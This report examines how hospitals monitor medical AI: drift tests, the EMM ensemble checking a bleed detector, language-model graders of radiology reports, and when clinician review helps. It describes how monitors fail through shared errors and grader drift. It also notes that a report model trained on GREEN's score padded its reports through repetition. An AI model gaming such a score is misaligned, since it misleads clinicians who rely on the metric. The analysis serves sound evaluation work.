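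The simplest correction divides the 5% by the number of tests. With 480 tests, each must then reach a p-value of about 0.0001, which keeps the chance of any false alarm in a given week at 5% or less. This correction also makes the tests less sensitive to real changes. In the age example, with 500 patients in each sample, the gap would have to exceed 14 percentage points instead of 8.6. If the hospital also split those patients into four equal groups, the gap within a group would have to exceed 28 points. The tests are therefore weakest in subgroups, where a serious loss of accuracy is easiest to overlook.

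A less strict approach limits the proportion of alarms that are false. Dolin and colleagues recommend versions that work on continuous data. If a hospital sets the limit at 10% and receives 30 alarms in a month, it should expect about three to be false. This is probably more useful than a guarantee of almost no false alarms if the team can investigate all 30, but it helps little if the team can investigate only two.

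Repeated checks also produce false alarms over time. A single test at the 5% level, run every week on an unchanged system, gives two or three false alarms a year. Methods based on betting avoid this problem. The monitor starts with an imaginary stake of $1 and places bets that are fair if nothing has changed. Under that assumption, the chance that the stake will ever reach $20 is at most one in 20, no matter how often anyone looks. If something has changed, good bets will make the stake grow.

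*Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (2026) applies this idea to clinical notes that AI scribes drafted at the University of California, San Francisco. Vendors often update such products unannounced. Monitors that adjusted their bets as notes arrived detected an update much faster than monitors with fixed rules. One of them used a language model to describe the change: the new drafts were more concise, and clinicians less often had to restructure them or cut irrelevant content. The hospital's AI team found this description more useful than an alarm alone.

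### Is most drift harmless?

The scribe update was a real change, and it seems to have been an improvement. It illustrates the main objection to drift tests, which is that most of the changes they detect do no harm, so staff will waste time on the alarms and eventually ignore them.

Clalit Health Services, an Israeli health organisation, uses a model to decide which chronically ill patients nurses should contact first. *A global log for medical AI* (2025) reports that in mid-2023 Clalit's monitor detected a shift in results for LDH, a blood enzyme. Investigators traced the shift to a new test kit introduced in March, then ran the model with and without a correction for the kit. The shift could have affected patients' scores if LDH had carried more weight in the model, but it was a minor input.

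Badea and colleagues tested the objection more directly. They altered the internal features of two public chest X-ray models in a way that mathematically could not affect the models' outputs. A monitor that tracked the features raised an alarm in all six trials, and one that tracked the outputs raised none. They also changed the images in 30 ways, such as blurring, rotating or darkening them. The feature monitor raised an alarm in 97% of these tests and the output monitor in 52%.

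Raising more alarms did not make a monitor better at predicting how much a model would worsen. Badea and colleagues tried to predict how much each alteration would worsen the models' probabilities. The size of the change in the outputs was clearly a better guide than the size of the change in the features, which did no better than assuming an average loss every time. However, one of the feature-based measures best predicted the loss of AUC, so a hospital can't rely on the output monitor alone. The alterations were artificial, and both models had fallen short of the quality standard that the researchers set beforehand, although two better models gave the same main result.

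Defenders of drift tests can reply that average performance may look acceptable even when the software does worse for one group of patients. In the Toronto hospitals, the shifts that followed changes in blood testing came with much larger losses for some diagnoses than for others. Kore and colleagues add that an audit can miss a fall in accuracy if its sample no longer matches the hospital's patients. Suppose software is right for 92% of men and 80% of women, and a hospital audits 90 men and 10 women each month because that was once its mix of patients. The audit will show 91% accuracy. If the patient mix reverses but the audit sample stays the same, the audit will still show 91% when the true figure is 81%. A simple test on patients' sex would detect the change.

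The reply is convincing if an alarm prompts an inspection before anyone judges the software. Kore and colleagues suggest using drift to decide when to collect new reference diagnoses. Frequent alarms would still make this burdensome, since a full audit can take days or weeks of a specialist's time. A sensible first step is to find out what changed and have a radiologist review about 20 of the affected scans. A full audit would follow only if the outputs have also changed or the inspection reveals errors.

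The hospital would still need some audits on a fixed schedule. If the diabetes threshold changes but the patients stay the same, no drift test on the inputs or outputs will detect the change, and a hospital that checks accuracy only after an alarm could keep using the outdated model indefinitely.

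## Can a second model check the first, case by case?

A monitoring model is a second model that assesses, one case at a time, whether the first model's output can be trusted. Drift tests and control charts may show that a bleed detector has become less accurate, but not whether a radiologist should believe its output on a particular scan. Once in use, a monitoring model needs no reference diagnosis, so it can alert radiologists before they write the report.

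### What a hospital can do without access to the model

Most methods for estimating a neural network's uncertainty work inside the network. Monte Carlo dropout runs the same scan through the network many times, switching off a different random part of the network each time. Greater variation in the answers means greater uncertainty. A Bayesian neural network stores a range of plausible values for each internal weight, which produces a range of answers. A deep ensemble is a set of copies of one model, each trained from a different random starting point, and the spread of their answers measures the uncertainty.

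These methods require the model's weights, its training data or its intermediate results, and vendors of black-box systems don't share any of these. Some products don't even display a probability. For example, a Stanford team (Fang, Johnston and colleagues, 2025, *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI*) set out to monitor a commercial bleed detector that returns only a yes or no and marks the suspicious slices.

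The hospital still has the scan and the model's answer. It can check whether the scan looks unusual, or run other models on the same scan and see whether they agree.

### Five models read the same scan

The Stanford team took the second route and called the result the Ensembled Monitoring Model (EMM). It consists of five neural networks with different designs. The team trained each one separately to do the detector's job, using up to 18,370 head scans that the Radiological Society of North America had released for a 2019 competition. Each network independently checks each new scan for a bleed. The program then converts the number of networks that agree with the commercial detector into a level of confidence.

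| Networks that agree | Detector reports a bleed | Detector reports no bleed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Increased | Increased |
| 3 or 4 | Similar | Similar |
| 1 or 2 | Decreased | Similar |
| 0 | Decreased | Decreased |

Carey reports in *Stanford AIDE lab proposes radiology AI safety monitoring model* that the radiologist sees the level as a green, yellow or red signal. Red means the radiologist should set aside the detector's answer and read the scan in the usual way. The thresholds are stricter for scans the detector has cleared. If four of the five networks detect a bleed that the detector missed, the signal is still only yellow.

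Fang and colleagues tested EMM on 2,919 head scans from their own hospital, 45% of which showed a bleed.

| Networks that agree with the detector | Detector right | Detector wrong |
|---|---|---|
| All five | 1,479 | 138 |
| Fewer than five | 848 | 454 |

Agreement helped predict whether the detector was right. The detector was wrong on 9% of the scans where all five networks agreed with it and on 35% of the others. The published counts imply that 532 of its 592 errors were missed bleeds, out of 1,315 bleeds in total. That is a sensitivity of only 60%, so these scans may have been harder than a hospital's usual mix.

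### When false alarms outweigh the gains

The usefulness of a warning depends on how common bleeds are. Fang and colleagues resampled their scans to simulate settings where 30%, 15% or 5% of patients have one. They assumed that a radiologist would correct every error that got a red signal, but no radiologist saw the signals. They defined a false alarm as a red signal on a correct output.

Where the detector had reported a bleed, accuracy rose by a relative 4.7%, 11% and 38% at the three prevalences. At 5% prevalence, about 46% of the detector's positive outputs are right, and the corrections would raise that to about 63%. The figures come from the preprint, but Carey reports nearly the same ones from the version published in npj Digital Medicine in October 2025, with a gain of up to 38.57% and false alarms on fewer than 1% of scans.

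The published gains and false-alarm rates are hard to weigh against each other because the gains are relative to the detector's correct outputs, while the false-alarm rates appear to be shares of all scans. The table converts both into approximate numbers of scans.

| Per 1,000 scans | 30% prevalence | 15% prevalence | 5% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector's false positives | 26 | 32 | 36 |
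| False positives with a red signal | 8 | 10 | 11 |
| Correct positives with a red signal | 9 | 5 | 1 |
| Bleeds the detector missed | 122 | 61 | 20 |
| Missed bleeds with a red signal | 23 | 11 | 4 |
| Correctly cleared scans with a red signal | 11 | 13 | 14 |

For positive outputs, Fang and colleagues conclude that the gains outweigh the false alarms at every prevalence. Corrections clearly outnumber false alarms at 15% and 5%, but the two are about equal at 30%. For cleared scans, they found a net benefit only at 30%. At 5%, a radiologist would recheck 18 scans and find four missed bleeds.

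That might still be worth doing, since a missed bleed can be fatal and a false alarm only requires a second look. But the benefit is smaller than four extra bleeds caught, because the radiologist was going to read these scans anyway and would have found some of the bleeds without a warning, and may overlook others even with one. The team also chose its thresholds after seeing how accurate the detector was at each level of agreement. If it did so on the same scans, as seems likely, the results on other scans will be somewhat worse.

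A hospital that wants to set its own thresholds needs to know its own prevalence, which may differ from what it expects. The preprint describes 30% as close to the rate in Stanford's emergency department and 5% as close to the rate among outpatients. But its methods section, using 8,935 scans from 2024, reports rates of 6.5% for emergency patients, 9.1% for outpatients and 34.8% for ward patients. Based on those figures, warnings about cleared scans would work best on the wards and rather poorly in the emergency department.

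### Errors that all the checkers share

In 138 of the detector's 592 errors (23%), all five networks agreed with the wrong answer, and the radiologist would have seen a green signal. The counts indicate that 117 of the 532 missed bleeds would have produced a green signal, about 100 a red one, and the rest a yellow one. A missed bleed was therefore slightly more likely to get a green signal than a red one.

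If the five networks made their mistakes independently, they would seldom all misread the same scan. If each misread half of the scans that the detector got wrong, all five would misread only 3% of them (0.5⁵). To reach 23% with independent errors, each network would have to misread about three quarters of those scans (0.745⁵ ≈ 0.23). More plausibly, a minority of the scans are hard for nearly every model, and the networks do much better on the rest.

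Fang and colleagues found that the shared errors mostly involved extremely faint bleeds, or features such as calcification that look like blood. In a separate analysis of 281 scans, the volume of blood was by far the best predictor of whether the networks would agree with the detector on a bleed. EMM is therefore most reassuring about large bleeds, which radiologists are least likely to need help with. In a later policy brief, Fang and colleagues add that the scans EMM gets wrong are typically hard for radiologists too, so the radiologist reading the scan may well make the same mistake.

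Shared training adds to the problem. All five networks started from networks trained on the same collection of everyday photographs, then learned from the same competition scans and labels. If the competition contained few bleeds of a certain kind, or its labellers tended to overlook them, all five would have the same gap whatever their design. The vendor's training data may overlap with these scans or share their weaknesses, but the vendor hasn't disclosed what it used. Adding more networks of the same kind helps only up to a point, since performance on one of the team's two measures of error detection stopped improving after four.

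General-purpose models also tend to fail together. *ClinEdge* (2026) tested seven AI systems on 32 difficult cases from real patients. All seven failed 11 of the cases, and only one case had no failures. On average, any two systems passed or failed together in 74% of cases, compared with the 67% expected if they had failed independently. Six of the seven recommended the same operation for a patient who didn't need surgery, and a hospital that compared their answers would have taken the agreement as strong confirmation. The benchmark consists of edge cases, so the failure rate doesn't apply to ordinary patients, but edge cases are where a second opinion would be most useful.

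### Detecting unusual inputs

A monitor can also check the scan itself, without using the detector's answer. It reduces each image to a set of features, as some drift tests do, measures how far they lie from the features of familiar images, and flags the scan if the distance exceeds a cut-off. This works well for catching a scan of the wrong body part, a badly positioned patient or a corrupted file. The detector and all five EMM networks might agree on such images by accident, because none of them has learned to recognise an image it shouldn't read.

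A hospital that doesn't have the vendor's training images has to compare new scans with its own old ones. The monitor then flags scans that are unusual for the hospital, even though similar scans may have been common in the training data. It can also miss types of scan that are common in the hospital but were absent from the training data. As in the FAMOS study, the number of scans it flags depends largely on where the hospital sets the cut-off.

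An image can be unusual without being difficult. A metal plate in the skull makes a scan unusual, but a large bleed next to it is still easy to see. A faint bleed is easy to miss even on an otherwise typical scan. Suppose a detector makes 100 errors on 1,000 scans, and the monitor flags 50 scans as unusual. Even if the detector's error rate on those 50 is 20%, twice its overall rate, they contain only 10 of the errors, and the other 90 are on unflagged scans.

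### Language models that grade reports

Researchers use a language model to grade a generated report against one that a radiologist wrote about the same scan. They do this instead of checking for agreement with other models because a generated report doesn't give a single yes-or-no answer to compare.

An influential early version is GREEN, from Ostmeier, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *GREEN*. The grader lists the findings on which the two reports match and counts six types of error:

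- a finding that the radiologist did not report
- a missing finding
- a wrong location
- a wrong severity
- a comparison with an earlier scan that the radiologist did not make
- a missing comparison that describes a change

It also sorts the errors into those that could affect the patient's care and those that could not. Only the first group counts in the score:

GREEN = matched findings ÷ (matched findings + clinically significant errors)

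A draft with six matched findings and two significant errors scores 6 ÷ 8, or 0.75. The score ranges from 0 to 1, and a draft with no matched findings gets 0. Ostmeier and colleagues wanted a grader that hospitals could run on their own computers, so they had GPT-4 grade 100,000 pairs of chest X-ray reports and trained smaller models to imitate it. GREEN therefore probably makes some of the same mistakes as GPT-4.

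The formula itself has a weakness, because extra matched findings offset errors. A longer draft with 12 matched findings and the same two errors scores 0.86, although it is just as dangerous. *RadMatch* (Corbière, Machado and colleagues, 2026) reports that when another team used GREEN's score to train a report-writing model, the model's reports became up to 2.5 times as long, mostly through repetition. The score also counts a missed collapsed lung and an understated fluid collection equally if the grader considers both significant.

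GREEN and its successors compare only the two reports, so they cannot determine which one fits the scan. If the draft mentions a small tumour that the radiologist overlooked, they count the tumour as an error. In routine use, incorporation bias makes the problem worse, because the radiologist usually starts from the draft when writing the report.

### How well graders agree with radiologists

Researchers usually measure agreement with Kendall's tau. They take every pair of drafts and check whether the grader and a radiologist agree on which is worse. A tau of 1 means the grader and radiologist always agree, and 0 means no relationship. Ignoring ties, 0.80 means they agree on 90% of pairs, and 0.40 means 70%.

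Corbière and colleagues, mostly at the French company Raidium, built a newer grader called RadMatch. It splits each report into single findings, matches them, and grades every difference by how urgently a doctor would have to act on it. On a set of 200 chest X-ray drafts, its error counts correlated with radiologists' counts at a tau of 0.79, compared with 0.63 for GREEN and 0.81 between radiologists. This comparison probably exaggerates the progress since 2024, because the 0.63 is for GREEN's score. When Ostmeier and colleagues added up the errors GREEN had found, they also got a tau of 0.79.

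CT reports are longer and harder to grade. RadMatch used a language model to plant errors in 300 chest and abdominal CT reports, and two radiologists read each one.

| Agreement with a radiologist on CT reports (tau) | RadMatch | CRIMSON, an earlier grader | Another radiologist |
|---|---|---|---|
| All errors | 0.53 | 0.44 | 0.69 |
| Clinically significant errors | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.40 |

RadMatch does as well as the radiologists on significant errors mainly because the radiologists agree so little with one another. Every planted error was meant to be significant, but the radiologists rated only 29% of the errors they recorded as significant. A better language model may not improve RadMatch much on significant errors. Seven of the eight models the team tried in RadMatch had a tau between 0.40 and 0.48 on these errors, and GPT-6 Astra, the newest, was not clearly better than models that run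 on a hospital's own computers.

Three radiologists also checked 1,091 of RadMatch's decisions on 60 pairs of reports, most of which included a draft from a real report-writing model. They confirmed 93.6% of the errors it had counted, but agreed with only 75 of its 100 "significant" ratings and upgraded ten other errors to significant. A hospital that asked a radiologist to review every error RadMatch rated significant would therefore waste about a quarter of the reviews, a much smaller share than with most of the alerts described so far.

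Asking a language model directly for the number of errors worked about as well as RadMatch's longer procedure on most of the tests, and better at counting all errors in CT reports. But the longer procedure lets people trace each error to a pair of sentences. Tracing errors this way showed, for example, that one model's reports mentioned a hysterectomy in 84% of abdominal scans, including 86% of those where the radiologist had described a prostate.

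Graders can also distort the size of a change. *Towards Better Aligned LLM Judges for Radiology Report Evaluation* (2026) found that most combinations of model and instructions counted too many errors in reports with fewer than six errors and too few in reports with more than six. If a report-writing system deteriorated from three significant errors per report to nine, such a grader's counts would understate the decline. Agreement was weaker on the rarer types of error, with a tau between 0.26 and 0.47.

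### High agreement with few errors caught

Some results outside radiology look better. In *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge*, a grader agreed with physicians on 93.1% of a chatbot's answers to patients' questions about surgery. Its kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.85. *Artificial Authority*, a review, describes a grader for summaries of patients' records. Its scores correlated with clinicians' scores at about 0.82, and it took 22 seconds per summary, while physicians took around ten minutes.

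As with detectors, high agreement can hide missed errors when errors are rare. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) compares two graders that each agree with clinicians on 95 of 100 notes, five of which are unsafe. One misses all five unsafe notes, while the other catches all five but also rejects five safe ones. In practice, something close to the first case occurred in a study of a system that advises doctors who treat children. Graders agreed with physicians when rating safety on a scale, but when they could only pass or fail each answer, they passed 89% to 100% of the answers that the physicians considered unsafe.

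Graders are particularly weak at detecting omissions. Abou Mrad and colleagues cite a test in which researchers removed one fact from a clinical note and asked graders to tell the edited note from the original. Eight grader designs did little better than chance, though they were good at spotting added or altered facts. Telling the graders to check for completeness didn't fix this. Results improved when the grader went through the recorded consultation fact by fact and looked for each one in the note.

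### A panel of graders for a million exams

The largest planned test is of a panel of language models. In *FDA Awards Cognita Imaging $1.29M to Validate LLM-as-a-Jury Evaluation*, Pennic (2026) reports that the FDA is paying Cognita Imaging to develop a method in which several models grade the same report and a program combines their verdicts. The 18-month contract began on 22 June 2026 and covers about a million exams. The method builds on GREEN. The project's leader, Akshay Chaudhari, co-wrote both GREEN and EMM.

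A million exams would include enough rare diseases and unusual scanners to show differences that a normal study of a few hundred cases can't detect. Radiologists will review the cases with the largest discrepancies and decide, among other things, whether the report-writing model or the panel was wrong.

This plan deals with errors that only one grader makes, but it misses errors the whole panel shares, because those produce no disagreement to review. In the children's medicine study, the graders agreed with one another more than with the physicians, and a panel did no better than the best single grader. Flanders and colleagues, who used nine language models to monitor a bleed detector, concluded that a hospital must keep testing for patterns in which most of the models fail.

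Radiologists would also have to review a random sample of the reports that the panel had passed. If they reread 3,000 and found no serious error, the true rate could still be as high as 0.1%, or about 1,000 reports in a million. Cognita also makes a model that drafts chest X-ray reports, so it has an interest in how strict the panel is, and the results will need outside scrutiny for that reason as well. The model received the FDA's breakthrough designation (Hall, 2026, *Generative Vision Language Model for Chest X-Ray Gets FDA’s Breakthrough Device Designation*).

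### Who checks the checker?

A monitoring model can become outdated even if nobody changes it. Suppose a vendor updates a bleed detector so that it finds fainter bleeds. EMM's networks, trained on scans released in 2019, may miss those bleeds, and the radiologist would then get red signals on some of the detector's best results. Fang and colleagues suggest tracking the level of agreement over time as a sign of drift. A fall in agreement would be worth investigating, but it could mean that the detector has become worse or better, or that the networks are less accurate on images from a new scanner.

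Graders that run on a vendor's language model can change without notice, and they are sensitive to how their instructions are worded. Abou Mrad and colleagues cite an audit of three commercial AI scribes in which a new instruction raised the grader's confirmation rate for suspected errors from 9.3% to 79.0%. *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation* warns that a grader's agreement with experts may vary with the task, the model, the prompt and the criteria. A hospital should therefore record the grader's exact version and instructions, and treat it as a new grader if either changes.

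The hospital can keep a fixed set of reports that clinicians have already assessed and have the grader score them again every month, to distinguish a change in the grader from a change in the system it monitors. If the scores for the old reports change, the grader has changed. If they stay the same while scores for new reports fall, the cause is probably the report-writing system or the mix of patients. Abou Mrad and colleagues recommend that clinicians also review new cases, including random ones that the grader passed, because old reports can't show how well it grades reports on current patients. The reviewers should not see the grader's scores. Abou Mrad and colleagues also suggest tracking how often the reviewers and the grader disagree on a cumulative sum chart, so the grader would need much the same monitoring as the original system.

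EMM also takes work to set up. Each disease needs its own networks and labelled scans, so a hospital with ten products would have fifty networks to maintain. Fang and colleagues found that extra training data helped little after about 10,000 scans, and that a quarter of their data was nearly enough. At 5% prevalence, small networks trained on 918 scans did best, perhaps because larger ones had fitted too closely to training data in which 41% of patients had a bleed. Their policy brief also reports differences in performance by gender, age and race. If the detector is weak in the same groups, both the output and the warnings about it will be least reliable for those patients.

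Many graders have had little checking. Abou Mrad and colleagues cite a review of 49 healthcare studies that used graders, 13 of which involved no validation by human experts. The FDA has not yet set a standard for evaluating them. Its discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, is open for comment until October 2026 and is neither draft nor final guidance. According to Abou Mrad and colleagues, the FDA asks in the paper how a manufacturer should evaluate a machine that supervises another.

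An accurate warning helps only if it changes what the clinician does, and the EMM study assumed that it would without testing this. The closest evidence is the trial by Qazi and colleagues, in which physicians scored higher when they saw traffic-light ratings and a benchmark figure. The planted errors in that trial were probably easier for other models to spot than the faint bleeds that all five of EMM's networks missed.

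The effect of the green signals matters as much as the effect of the red ones. At 30% prevalence, 1,000 scans would include about 23 missed bleeds with a red signal and 27 with a green one. Suppose the red signals led radiologists to find ten bleeds they would otherwise have overlooked. If the green signals made them read faster and overlook ten they would otherwise have found, the total number of bleeds found would not change. A trial could measure both effects by having radiologists read similar scans with and without the signals. Until then, a hospital could reduce the risk by showing only the red signals.

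## Does a human check still help when the system outperforms the clinician or reads alone?

A clinician who checks a system's outputs can correct its mistakes, but may also replace correct outputs with wrong ones. As the system becomes more accurate, the clinician has fewer mistakes to correct and more chances to change a correct output to a wrong one. Beyond some level of accuracy, checking every case could increase the number of errors.

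### When review reduces errors

Let e be the system's error rate, c the share of its errors that the clinician corrects, and o the share of its correct outputs that the clinician wrongly overrides. Review reduces the total number of errors if

c × e > o × (1 − e)

The table applies this to a clinician who corrects 60% of a system's errors and wrongly overrides 2% of its correct outputs.

| Per 1,000 cases | Error rate 5% | Error rate 2% |
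|---|---|---|
| System's errors | 50 | 20 |
| Errors the clinician corrects | 30 | 12 |
| Correct outputs the clinician spoils | 19 | 20 |
| Errors after review | 39 | 28 |

With these values, the break-even error rate is o ÷ (c + o), or 3.2%. A hospital can't assume that c and o will stay the same after an upgrade. A better system's remaining errors are probably harder to spot, which lowers c. Clinicians who trust it more will override it less often, which lowers o.

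When a clinician overrules a system that gives a yes-or-no output, one of the two is right, so review reduces errors if clinicians are right in more than half of these cases. A hospital can check this with reference diagnoses for the overruled cases alone, though it would need a wider sample to learn how many of the system's errors clinicians accepted.

### Who is right when they disagree

Wrongful overrides can be much more common than 2%. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, Yi, Chae and colleagues (2026) tested 13 clinicians in Seoul on 100 eardrum images. The clinicians diagnosed the images alone and then, three months later, with a model's diagnosis in view. Their accuracy rose from 64% alone to 90% with the model, but the model by itself was 95% accurate.

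Clinicians rejected the model's recommendation in 104 readings where their first diagnosis had differed from it. Their final diagnosis was right in 33 of these (32%). Junior residents were right in 8 of 48, and professors in 11 of 26. Based on the published counts, clinicians corrected slightly more than half of the model's errors and overrode about 8% of its correct outputs. At those rates, review would reduce errors only if the model were wrong on more than about 13% of images.

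Some of these overrides were not carefully considered. In 33 readings, a clinician who had first given the right diagnosis, which matched the model's, gave a wrong one three months later with the model's answer on the screen. Yi and colleagues attribute these changes to ordinary variation from one reading to the next. The clinicians spent a median of three seconds on each image, although they were allowed a minute. The test probably also favoured the model, because it included only images on which two specialists had agreed, and the model had learned from images labelled in the same way.

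Other studies give very different results. In *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists*, a comparison from Singapore, consultants were right in almost half of their disagreements with the software, and junior residents in a third of theirs. *The AI implementation gap in trauma radiography* (Gurabi, Hosseini-Begtary and colleagues, 2026) covers routine X-rays of injured patients in Budapest, where radiologists could choose to look at the output of fracture-detection software. *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children* covers children with osteogenesis imperfecta, a disease that makes bones break easily.

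| Clinicians and task | Disagreements with the system | Clinicians right |
|---|---|---|
| Seoul, eardrum images | 104 | 32% |
| Singapore, mammograms, junior residents | 838 | 33% |
| Singapore, mammograms, senior residents | 380 | 37% |
| Singapore, mammograms, consultants | 319 | 45% |
| Budapest, injuries, software optional | 144 | 47% |
| Children with fragile bones, at least five of seven radiologists | 86 | 88% |

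The last figure is high partly because it counts only cases where most of a group of radiologists disagreed with the software, and a group's verdict is usually more reliable than one person's. But it is also evidence that a system can perform so poorly on an unusual group of patients that review is clearly worthwhile. The software had missed a fracture in 52 of the 76 cases where the radiologists were right.

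### Missed disease and false alarms

These percentages count every error equally, but a missed fracture and a false mark have different consequences. In Budapest, Gurabi and colleagues compared the software and the radiologists on 1,143 findings from February 2024, including 567 fractures. The software was right on 1,075 and the radiologists on 1,067, almost the same number. But the radiologists missed more fractures than the software (57 versus 37) and reported fewer that did not exist (19 versus 31).

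The hospital did not record when radiologists opened the software's results, so some may have seen a correct mark and rejected it, while others may never have looked. Gurabi and colleagues suggest testing a rule requiring radiologists to respond to each result. They also describe a proposal to run the software after the radiologist's first reading to flag possible misses. In February, this could have drawn attention to all 57 missed fractures, but radiologists would also have had more false marks to dismiss.

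*Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026) measured a similar exchange on a much larger scale. In England's programme, two people read each mammogram, and others arbitrate when they disagree. The researchers replaced the second reader with a Google model on stored mammograms from 45,602 women and asked 22 readers, working in pairs, to arbitrate. They followed the women's records for 39 months to find cancers nobody had noticed at the time.

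Before arbitration, the first reader or the model had recalled 65.4% of the women with cancer, and specificity was 88.2%. Arbitration lowered sensitivity to 49.2% and raised specificity to 96.8%. The arbitrators cancelled about 3,860 unnecessary recalls, but also the recalls of about 117 women with cancer. This greatly reduced the total number of errors, but did more harm than good if one missed cancer matters more than 33 unnecessary recalls.

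The arbitrators overruled the model's recall of 93 women who had cancer. The original readers had detected 13 of these cancers at that screening, and the other 80 were found later. The model had marked the wrong place in 36 of the 84 women for whom experts had marked the cancer's position, so the arbitrators had reason to reject those marks. They had earlier mammograms for 75% of the 93 women, compared with about half of all the cases they arbitrated with the model. A breast that looked unchanged since the earlier mammogram may have wrongly reassured them.

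Second readers do not seem to have deferred too much to AI. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* reports that they were more willing to overturn a wrong opinion from AI than one from a colleague, with about twice the odds of reaching the right final decision. They also dismissed a small number of cancers that the AI had correctly identified. Final accuracy was still lower when AI read first (80.8%) than when a person did (85.0%), because the AI raised more false alarms at the chosen threshold.

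### Clinicians with AI compared with AI alone

Trials of written or simulated cases mostly show that AI helps clinicians, but not that clinicians improve on a strong model. In *From Tool to Teammate*, a randomised trial, clinicians with conventional resources scored 75%, those who consulted AI after forming their own opinion scored 82%, and those who consulted it first scored 85%. The AI alone scored 87%, which was not significantly different from the scores of clinicians who used it. For the final diagnosis and next steps, clinicians who saw the AI's opinion first did 8.9% better than those who saw it second. Cusacovich and colleagues also found no significant difference between doctors with AI and the AI alone, but their trial had only 13 doctors and could have missed a large difference.

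By contrast, human review improves the output of a weak system. *AI-Based EMG Reporting* describes a randomised trial of software that writes reports on electrical tests of nerves and muscles. On a scale where 1 is best, the software alone scored 0.70, while physicians scored 0.94 both with and without it. Review therefore improved the software's reports, but they were no better than those physicians wrote without it.

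The value of review therefore depends on whether clinicians can recognise the particular errors a system makes, as well as on whether the clinician or the system is more accurate overall. A clinician who is right less often than the system can still improve its results by intervening only when the error is obvious. In *AI assistance for fetal ultrasound interpretation in a multi-reader study*, readers disagreed with the AI on 30% of the findings it missed. Even that rate could improve results if they rarely rejected a correct output.

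### Microsoft's diagnostic system

The largest reported gap between a system and doctors comes from Microsoft's MAI-DxO, the subject of a paper in *Science* in October 2026. The system has a language model act as a panel of doctors who propose diagnoses, challenge one another and choose tests. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports that MAI-DxO was right on 83% of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36% for generalist physicians who could use reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, it scored 80% and the physicians scored 47%.

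*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), an earlier account of the system, describes the simulation. The doctor or the AI begins with a short description of a patient and asks for more information. A second language model, the Gatekeeper, answers from the full case record. If the record lacks a requested test result, the Gatekeeper makes up a plausible one. A third model judges the final diagnosis.

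In that version, 21 physicians were right only 20% of the time, but they were not allowed to use search engines or other online sources. The rise to 36% in the later study suggests that this rule put them at a disadvantage, though the two groups may have differed in other ways. Generalists would also normally refer many of these patients to a specialist.

None of the journal cases in the 2025 version involved a healthy patient or a harmless complaint, so the researchers could not measure how often MAI-DxO finds disease that isn't there. The emergency cases partly answer the objection that the system was tested only on rare diseases. But in a simulation, anyone who asks the right question always gets the information. In one case, MAI-DxO asked whether a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser, and the Gatekeeper confirmed it, but a real patient might have denied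 it. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) points out that the simulation did not show whether patients would do better. Microsoft plans a study in a hospital.

The physicians in these studies competed with the system rather than checking its answers, so the results give an estimate of e but not of c or o. The system also made enough errors that review could still help. At an error rate of 20%, a physician who corrected only one in ten errors would improve the results, as long as they changed fewer than one in 40 of the correct diagnoses to wrong ones.

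Studies of other language models differ on where supervision matters most. epocrates' *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026) summarises a study in which OpenAI's o1, now an old model, outperformed physicians on tasks that included real emergency cases. It recommends such models as a second opinion, especially early on, when little information is available. Researchers at Mass General Brigham tested 21 models on 29 published cases and found them good at the final diagnosis. But every model failed to produce an adequate differential diagnosis, the list of possible diseases that guides the choice of early tests, more than 80% of the time. Doctors who check only the final answer would miss this weakness.

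### X-rays that no radiologist reads

In autonomous reading, a system issues a result on some cases without a clinician reading them. So far, it is used mainly for chest X-rays with no abnormality. According to AuntMinnie, ChestLink, from the Lithuanian company Oxipit, gained a CE mark for this use in March 2022, which allows it to be sold in the European Union. HIT Consultant describes ChestLink's certificate as the world's first for autonomous chest X-ray analysis in Class IIb, the second-highest European risk class. It also reported in March 2026 that the Swedish company Sectra had agreed to buy Oxipit.

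Sectra's *Oxipit CXR Autonomous AI* says that the software signs off normal X-rays automatically and sends all others to a radiologist, with suspected findings marked. Sectra recommends it to hospitals that already use a "semi-autonomous workflow", so a hospital that owns the product may still be reading normal X-rays. Oxipit (2025) announced a pilot at Vestre Viken, a Norwegian hospital trust. Oxipit says that Leiden University Medical Centre in the Netherlands, which takes about 23,000 chest X-rays a year, has also adopted the software.

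British hospitals can't yet let AI report chest X-rays on its own. Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026) explain in *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* that the UK's rules on medical radiation require a human to sign each report. The report must also cover what the result means for the patient. A lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss may need a CT scan even if the X-ray is normal, and software that analyses only the image can't take that history into account. Data-protection law would probably also require hospitals to let patients opt out of autonomous reporting.

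### How much disease does the software miss?

Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects*, reviewed 11 studies of software that separates normal from abnormal chest X-rays and estimated a combined sensitivity of 97.8%. The share of cleared X-rays that are really abnormal is more relevant to patients who receive an automatic "normal". The last column of this table gives that share for four of the studies, calculated from the review's counts.

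| Patients | Abnormal X-rays in the sample | Sensitivity | Abnormal X-rays among those cleared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danish hospitals | 72% | 99.1% | 7.7% |
| A Singapore hospital | 61% | 97.6% | 5.0% |
| Visa applicants in the United Arab Emirates | 1.5% | 96.2% | 0.08% |
| General population in India | 0.3% | 66.7% | 0.10% |

The Indian software missed a third of the abnormal X-rays, yet only one in 1,000 of those it cleared was abnormal, because few of the people X-rayed had anything wrong. The Danish software missed fewer than one in 100 abnormal X-rays, but about one in 13 of those it cleared was abnormal. A hospital can't judge a product from either figure without knowing how common abnormal X-rays are among its own patients. Studies also define "normal" differently. Some count old scars and harmless variations as abnormal, which makes the software appear to miss more, although the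 patients may not need treatment.

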